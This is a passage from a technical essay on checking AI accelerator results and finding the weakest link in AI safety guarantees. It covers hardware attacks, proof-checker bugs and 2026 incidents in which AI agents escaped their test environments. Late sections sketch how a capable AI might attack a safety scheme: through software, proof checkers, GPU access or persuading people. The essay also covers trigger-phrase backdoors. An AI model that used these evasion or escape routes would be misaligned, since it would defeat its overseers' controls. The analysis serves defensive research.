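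For n = 8,192, the extra row and column add about 0.02% to the arithmetic, though the actual overhead depends on how well the checksums fit into the accelerator's software. The method checks one product at a time, so the size of the model doesn't limit it. Its main assumption is that faults are accidental. The checksums are Freivalds' algorithm with a fixed vector of ones, so a hostile chip can evade them by adding 1 to two opposite corners of any square of four entries and subtracting 1 from the other two, which leaves every row and column sum unchanged.

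*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) explains that rounding errors can also hide faults from a checksum when results are stored in the low-precision, 16-bit BF16 format. BF16 stores numbers between 512 and 1,024 only as multiples of 4, so each entry can be off by up to 2. In a row of 8,192 such numbers, these errors typically add up to about 100, enough to hide a fault that changes one entry by 50. Outsiders also can't add checksums to the multiplications that dominate training, because these run in closed software from the chipmakers.

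Fault tests that flip only single bits can make a checksum seem better than it is. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the gates of a commercial-class GPU for over three million simulator hours. Most of the bit flips that reached the results changed more than one bit.

### Two providers and a referee

Refereed delegation gives the same job to two or more computing providers. If they return different results, a referee finds out which is wrong without repeating the whole job. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted it to training and running neural networks:

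1. Each provider sends short digests of the model's state at several points in the training. The referee finds the first interval in which the digests diverge, and the providers repeat that interval with more frequent digests until the dispute is about a single training step.
2. The providers send digests for every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first one with the same inputs but different outputs.
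3. The referee does that operation and rejects the provider whose output was wrong.

With 20 digests per round, each provider repeats less than 6% of its work. The client gets the right answer as long as one provider is honest, and the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The providers' chips must produce identical results, down to the last bit, or honest providers would end up disputing rounding differences. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a software library that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. On an A100, it made Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tested, take 98% longer to run and 126% longer to fine-tune. Two providers fine-tuning the model would use about 4.5 times the resources of one ordinary run. The library worked only with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per provider, so it was far from ready for a frontier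 training run. *TAO* (2025) instead tolerates small differences during a dispute and uses a calculated error bound or a committee vote to settle the dispute over the final operation.

A shared hardware flaw is more serious than a dispute because if both providers use chips with the same design error, they return the same wrong answer and nobody calls the referee. An "honest" provider therefore needs hardware that works correctly as well as good intentions.

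### Checking a random sample

An auditor who can't check everything can repeat a random part of the work. The auditor has to trust the machine that repeats it, and the extra computation is roughly proportional to the share repeated. In principle this works for a model of any size, because the auditor can recompute one layer at a time. Exact comparison again needs reproducible arithmetic. *TOPLOC* instead uses compact digests that allow for rounding differences in a model's intermediate values. It detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, but this doesn't show that it would detect a change designed to evade it.

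Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, combined sampling with cryptographic proofs. Their system divides a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and records a binding commitment to the values that pass between them. It then proves the first and last chunks and three random ones from the other 161. If one of the 161 is wrong, the chance of selecting it is

3 / 161 ≈ 1.9%

It would take 37 independent audits of the same fault to have a 50% chance of detecting it, and 160 to have a 95% chance. Proving even this small sample took 1,259 seconds. Sampling is therefore good at finding a provider that cheats all the time or a chip that fails often, but poor at preventing a single dangerous error.

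The order of events matters as much as in Freivalds' algorithm. If the provider can compute the sample from its own commitments, it can invent a result, check which chunks would be sampled, and try again until the sample misses the false chunks. On GPT-2, a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore want an outside party to record the commitments before choosing the sample.

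### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

An AI company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced a particular reply while keeping the model's weights secret. Whoever checks the proof has to trust the checking program, the machine it runs on, and some cryptographic assumptions, but not the company's accelerators, staff or software.

Until recently, this took too much computation for large models. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that it took at least 10,000 times as much as running the program. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a research prototype that needs much less. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anthropic and its academic partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but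 uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A proof takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió una respuesta* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. Merbaum and colleagues quote figures showing that FlashProve takes about a minute for a 1,024-token prompt.

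These measurements are Anthropic's own, and 1,024 tokens is also the longest text the prototype can handle. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims its design can support the larger DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. Proofs of training are much less advanced. Arun and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for a single training step of a network that is very small by current standards.

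FlashProve's proofs cover a whole-number version of the model that always picks the highest-scoring token. Companies normally serve floating-point versions, which often choose tokens with some randomness. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, points out that none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point version matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to prove its replies. Lim and Yong's whole-number models also differed from the floating-point reference, choosing the same next token about 85% of the time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, aims to prove replies from models served in the usual formats, but it needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

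A proof can also be sound without being zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) proves exact inference, but each proof leaks a little information about the calculation, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. *Sable* therefore recommends its method only for models whose weights are already public.

| Method | What people must trust | Overhead | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' check in a trusted environment (Tramèr and Boneh) | The trusted processor and its secret random numbers | Runs at no more than about 40% of an unchecked graphics card's speed | VGG16, about 138 million parameters |
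| Coded check (Merbaum and colleagues) | The client's own device | Almost none for the server, but the client does the nonlinear steps | Llama 4, 400 billion |
| Checksums | Faults are accidental, and the comparison works | About 0.02% more arithmetic for n = 8,192, more in practice | No fixed limit |
| Refereed delegation (Arun and colleagues) | One honest provider with working hardware, and the referee | About 4 to 4.5 times the cost of one ordinary run | Llama-3.1-8B, 8 billion |
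| Random recomputation | The auditor's machine, and a sample nobody can predict | Roughly the share repeated | No fixed limit |
| Sampled proofs (Lim and Yong) | The checking program, cryptography, and a sample nobody can predict | 1,259 seconds to prove 5 of 163 chunks | Llama-2-70B, 70 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (Anthropic) | The checking program and cryptography | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion |

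### Voting between different machines

Some calculations have no cheap check, and then the remaining option is to do them more than once. Suppose three processors do the same calculation and the system uses the majority's answer. Each fails with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the chance that the majority fails is

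3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 1/1,000, this is about 3 in a million, or 330 times better than one processor.

The formula breaks down if even a few failures have a common cause. Suppose that 1% of each processor's failures come from something that hits all three at once, such as a design error or a power surge. The common cause then has a probability of 10⁻⁵, and the total is

10⁻⁵ + 3 × (0.00099)² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵

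More than three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so making the processors' independent failures ten times rarer would still leave the total at about 10⁻⁵. The common cause would contribute as much risk as the independent failures even if it accounted for only 0.3% of each processor's failures.

Diverse redundancy is meant to remove common causes of failure by using independently designed systems. The best-known example is the Boeing 777 airliner. *Triple-Triple Redundant 777 Primary Flight Computer* (1996), by Boeing's Y. C. Yeh, describes the aircraft's three main flight computers, each containing three different processors, from AMD, Intel and Motorola. A design error in one type of processor should therefore affect only one processor in each computer. The processors also required different compilers, but their programs were compiled from the same source code,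 so a mistake in that code could still affect all of them.

Writing the program several times does not solve this, because people working separately can make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and ran each version on a million random test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and in two cases eight versions failed at once.

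The experiment tested software, so it doesn't show how strongly errors in different chips are correlated. Those errors could have many common causes, such as an ambiguous instruction manual, shared design tools or a shared factory. Different accelerators also round differently, so a vote that requires identical outputs could reject correct answers. Voting is therefore much easier to apply to a small device, such as a gate or a guarantee processor, than to a whole accelerator.

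Unlike an aircraft, a gate can also safely do nothing. Three processors could each compare the requested speed with 100, and the gate could send the command only if all three approve. If they fail independently, the chance of wrongly sending a forbidden command falls to p³, or one in a billion, but the gate also wrongly blocks about 0.3% of permitted commands. Flight controls couldn't use this rule, because pilots need them to keep working when one processor disagrees.

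### Whether the chain of checkers ends

Every checker runs on hardware that may also be wrong, but in practice the chain of checkers can end because the job that must be trusted gets smaller at each step. An accelerator with billions of transistors does a calculation, a modest processor checks it, and a simple circuit compares the results from several such processors. Formal proofs can already cover the comparison circuit, and perhaps the modest processor too.

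FlashProve's fast checking program takes 21 seconds on one processor thread. If that thread runs at 3 GHz, a simple verified processor running at 100 MHz would need at least about ten minutes, and probably far longer because it does less in each cycle. That is too slow for a chatbot but acceptable for an audit. People can also check the proof on several machines from different manufacturers, which protects against manufacturing defects and hidden circuits as well as design errors.

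The checking program is another weak point. Anthropic's team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound and wrote a slow reference checker that accepts only what the theorem covers. The fast checker gave the same results as the reference checker on every test proof, but it hasn't been proved correct. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, Lean definitions and running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs hasn't been formally verified either. That matters less, because a bug there should produce a proof that fails the check, though it might also leak the weights.

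Another way to end the chain is to make the checking chip in a trusted factory, even one with older technology, and use it to check the output of a modern chip from an untrusted factory. Tramèr and Boneh report that earlier researchers, using general-purpose proofs, found this worthwhile only if the trusted factory's technology was more than two decades behind. With a smaller gap, the trusted chip could have done the computation itself more efficiently. Freivalds' algorithm makes the approach much more attractive for matrix products because it adds almost no work for the accelerator.

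People still have to trust that the last circuit in the chain works as designed and that it checks the right thing.

### What a correct result leaves open

A correct answer doesn't show what else the accelerator did. It could return the correct matrix product while using spare capacity to train a forbidden model, and Freivalds' algorithm would still accept its answers. Lim and Yong state that even proving every chunk would not establish how much physical computation took place. Enforcing a limit on training compute therefore still requires counters in the chips or a reliable inventory of the chips.

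A correct answer also doesn't show that the weights stayed secret. The accelerator might have copied them to another machine or revealed them through its power use. A zero-knowledge proof prevents leaks only through the contents of the proof. Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk the prototype doesn't address. Checking results also can't prevent a chip from withholding an answer.

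A network can be dangerous even when its computation is correct. If it outputs an unsafe motor speed of 200, a proof of inference shows only that this network produced that output, and a gate still has to block it. Exact checking would defeat backdoors that depend on an accelerator's rounding, because the rounding would be fixed. But if someone trained the network to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input, the harmful answer is the network's correct output and would pass the check.

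## Whether hardware is the weakest link

The argument that an AI system is safe depends on more than its hardware. The specification has to require the right behaviour, the world model has to describe the system's surroundings accurately, and the proof tools have to reject false proofs. The argument also depends on software that no proof covers, the configuration of networks and accounts, physical custody of the machines, and the people who run them. Proving the hardware correct adds little if an attacker can get in more easily another way.

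### The cheapest way to break a guarantee

The weakest link is the one that a given adversary can break at least cost. Let c(a, i) be the least that adversary a must spend to defeat the guarantee through link i, counting money, time and the risk of getting caught. The cost is infinite if the link is out of reach. If every link has to hold, breaking the guarantee costs

min(c(a, 1), c(a, 2), …, c(a, n))

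In an example with invented prices, a remote attacker could get past the gate that keeps a motor's speed at or below 100 by stealing an engineer's password for $1,000, finding a mistake in the specification for $50,000, or exploiting an error in the chip's design for $1 million. The password is the weakest link, so proving the chip's design correct would leave the cost of an attack at $1,000. Protecting the password better would raise the cost, but only to $50,000. Someone standing next to the motor could bypass the gate with a few dollars' worth of cable.

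The answer also depends on how many devices the adversary wants to break. If opening each sealed case costs $10,000 and finding a design error costs a one-time $10 million, the design error is cheaper for anyone attacking more than 1,000 devices.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer attacks flip bits in memory by repeatedly opening neighbouring rows. They work because a memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that can leak away. Researchers have known about the problem in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that it also affects an Nvidia GPU, the A6000. The paper found only about 16 flips per gigabyte, but these were enough to make neural networks less accurate. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation GPUs. The attacker only needs permission to run programs on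 the GPU, and every customer sharing it in a cloud has that permission.

Nvidia recommends defending against bit flips with error correction, which stores extra check bits with each block of data (researchers believe a block is 16 bytes). The code can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three can make it repair the data wrongly. Among roughly 190,000 flips on the four GPUs, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three. With error correction switched on, they caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. They also showed that an ordinary user could still gain administrator privileges.

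The Rowhammer attack broke the assumption that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Error correction relies on a weaker assumption, that few enough bits flip at once, and the attack broke that too. Only measurements, not a proof about the chip's logic, could have revealed that charge leaks between cells. But a proof can help once engineers know about the leakage. Memory makers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours, but these circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers overwhelm them. An attempt to prove that no row can open more than N times before the chip refreshes its neighbours, with N based on measurements, would have failed and exposed this weakness.

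All four GPUs use GDDR6 memory. Many accelerators in large AI clusters, including the H100, use high-bandwidth memory instead, so these flip rates may not apply to them.

### Speculative execution

Speculative-execution attacks, such as Spectre and Meltdown, steal data without changing it. A fast processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces that affect how long later operations take. An attacker can infer secrets from these timing differences.

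Older timing attacks needed a victim program that handled the secret in a revealing way. Kunz and Stoffel explain that speculative execution removes this requirement, because the attacker's own program can both cause and observe the leak, even for memory that no other program is using. Researchers have found many variants since 2018, some of which work on systems already patched against earlier ones.

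These attacks showed that a program can learn more than the instruction set allows it to read. A design-level proof that covers only the results of instructions would have missed them, but one that also covers timing, like Lau's for small processors, would have exposed the problem. Nobody appears to have produced a proof that covers timing for a high-performance commercial processor.

### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

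Trusted execution environments encrypt a program's memory and use secret keys to sign attestations. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. That was enough for them to extract a signing key from a fully patched Intel server, and they also extracted keys from a program running in AMD's newest trusted execution environment. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October, weeks after two other attacks.

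The attack also affects Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which extends this protection to GPUs. Chuang and colleagues passed its attestation check with a report from a GPU in a different computer, while running their own work unprotected. The attack needed no fault in the GPU's circuits, because the check didn't establish that the report came from the GPU doing the work. Dickson raises the same problem in asking whether the machine in the proof is the machine in use.

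Someone with a stolen key can sign false reports for any number of machines, unless the people reading the reports know which key belongs to which chip. This weakens the argument that an owner would have to break into enclosures one at a time. Some operators have responded by accepting only processors they know are in a secure place, which makes the guarantee depend on custody of the hardware again.

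The attack broke the assumption that nobody can watch the connection between processor and memory. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, so a proof that the hardware meets their specifications could have succeeded. If the specification had required secrecy even from someone watching the memory traffic, the proof would have failed, because repeated ciphertext reveals repeated data. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in current processors with a microcode update.

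Some attacks on these environments don't require physical access. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated AMD's integrity protection using software alone. It also lists a weak hash function that Google found in AMD's check on microcode updates. If the specification named that hash function, a proof that the circuit followed the specification would not have revealed the weakness.

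### Failures outside the hardware

The best evidence about the other links comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers, each with a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
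| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and users | 11 | A server applied an old update twice because its designers assumed that the network never duplicates messages |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, the build tool reported that any program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion only repeated its own precondition, so it was always true |
| The proved protocols | 0 | None |

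The team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol errors. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year in four comparable systems without proofs. So the proofs worked, and the failures were mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary of what the proofs covered.

One of the specification bugs is disputed. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of a system called IronFleet so that it no longer ignored duplicate requests, and the changed version still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to rule out duplicates. Even if they are right, a user who expected that protection could not have relied on the proof for it.

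The study by Fonseca and colleagues can't be used to rank hardware against the other links, because they excluded hardware from it. It also covers only three research prototypes, and a bug count doesn't measure what an attacker would have to spend to exploit the bugs.

More recent evidence shows that proof checkers can fail too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could make the kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accept any theorem. An independent checker called Nanoda also accepted the disproof, which exploited a different bug in Nanoda (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). If an adversary can write a proof that fools both checkers, using two independent checkers gives less protection than their separate error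 rates suggest.

AI helped find these flaws. Kumar used it to produce the disproof, and the notes for Lean's previous release (2026) credit GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find another kernel bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another flaw, which made a sham proof look as if it had been checked. These bugs matter most in schemes like Tegmark and Omohundro's, where an untrusted AI writes the proofs its programs need in order to run.

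Software underneath a proved program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a programmer's tests of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. According to an extract on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program itself but revealed two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

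AI agents got past the boundaries of their test environments several times in 2026. In the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, OpenAI's August report describes agents exploiting software flaws, exposed credentials and network connections. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes its models' break-ins at three organisations to a misconfiguration that left test machines connected to the internet. Neither report describes a hardware fault, and verified processors would have run the same flawed software and applied the same wrong settings. But the incidents don't show that the hardware would have withstood an attack, since the agents had easier routes.

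### How the answer changes with the adversary

For a remote attacker, the weakest link is usually software, configuration or a person with a password. Anthropic's models mostly needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The main exception is an attacker who can run programs on the same machine as the victim, and can therefore exploit Rowhammer and speculative execution. An operator can remove much of that risk without changing the chips by not sharing machines between customers.

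Hardware is often the weakest link against an owner with physical access. Consider a chip meant to report accurately how much computing its owner has done. The owner controls the operating system, the network and the staff, so the designers must treat all of these as hostile and rely only on the chip and whatever protects it. Chuang and colleagues' attack equipment cost less than $1,000, though using it also takes skill and time. A sealed enclosure would raise the cost of an attack, but proving the processor's logic correct would not.

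A state can put pressure on employees, interfere with a chip supplier or build a secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that could detect violations of an agreement on large-scale AI. One uses security features in the chips, and two use separate devices that monitor network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering.

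If each layer could detect a violation by itself, the state would have to defeat all of them to keep the violation secret. This would cost at least as much as defeating the most expensive layer, rather than the cheapest. If deceiving the chips costs $100 million and keeping every employee quiet costs $1 billion, a secret violation costs at least $1 billion, so a weakness in the chips matters much less. But Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chips and monitoring devices until much more research is done, and they are unsure how well the three layers based on people would work. Hardware could also still be the cheapest target for a state that wants to steal a model's weights, because one altered chip may be enough.

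A highly capable AI system can attack many parts of a safety scheme at once, and would probably start with software. The agents in the Hugging Face attack found previously unknown flaws and shared stolen credentials with each other. In a scheme that relies on machine-checked proofs, the proof checker is also an obvious target. An AI system that can run code on a GPU might have all the access that Lin and colleagues' attack needs. To attach a device to a memory connection, it would have to control a robot, or persuade or pay someone to do it. There is little evidence yet about which of these routes would be easiest for a system that finds flaws much faster than people do.

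### Are hardware proofs premature?

One position is that specifications and world models fail first, so it is too early to put much effort into proving hardware correct. Dickson takes a similar view, that the hardest problems are in modelling and specification. Fonseca and colleagues' results partly support this position. Only two of the 16 bugs they found were in specifications, but many of the 11 in the connecting code came from false assumptions about networks, disks or users, which are small failures of a world model. The errors that Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in accelerator specifications also support the position.

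The hardware attacks also support this position, because the speculative execution attacks and the attack on memory encryption both exploited something that the specification left out. Proving those processors correct against the specifications of the time would have taken a great deal of work and revealed neither weakness. Baker and colleagues raise a problem that no proof can solve. Even if inspectors can confirm that a training run stayed under a compute limit, someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger.

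But the position is less convincing when the chip's owner is the adversary, because the chip may then be the easiest thing to break, even if the specification is perfect. The position is also a better guide to which links fail first today than to which ones people should start working on first.

The opposing position is that AI will strengthen software, leaving hardware as the weakest link because it is slow to replace and impossible to patch. There is some evidence that AI can strengthen software. According to slides from Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI system translated zlib into Lean by itself, passed the library's tests and proved the code correct. The theorem on the slides is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it, so the tests still matter. Even so, 105 million runs without a memory error in the translated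 code is a strong result.

Hardware flaws can take much longer to fix than software flaws. Lean's developers published a fix for the kernel bug one hour after the report, according to the extract that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, though users still had to upgrade and recheck any proofs they didn't trust. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing, and Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones.

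The prediction about software is less certain, because AI also helps attackers. The same kind of system that can prove a compression library correct can find bugs in the proof checker. Better proofs also don't prevent someone from connecting a test machine to the internet by mistake, though AI tools might help notice the mistake. So software, configuration and people could remain the easiest targets for remote attackers for many years. Operators can also work around some hardware flaws, for example by refusing to share GPUs.

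If hardware does become the weakest link, people would need to have started work on it several years earlier. Suppose the software links become strong enough in five years. If replacing the chips takes 3.7 years, manufacturers can wait 1.3 years before they start adding the new hardware. If it takes 7.9 years, they are already 2.9 years late. These figures don't include the time needed to design the hardware or prove it correct.

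Before writing any proofs, engineers who started verifying hardware early would have to decide whether the attacker can share the GPU, measure delays or physically access the memory connection. A proof that assumed the wrong attacker would have to be redone.
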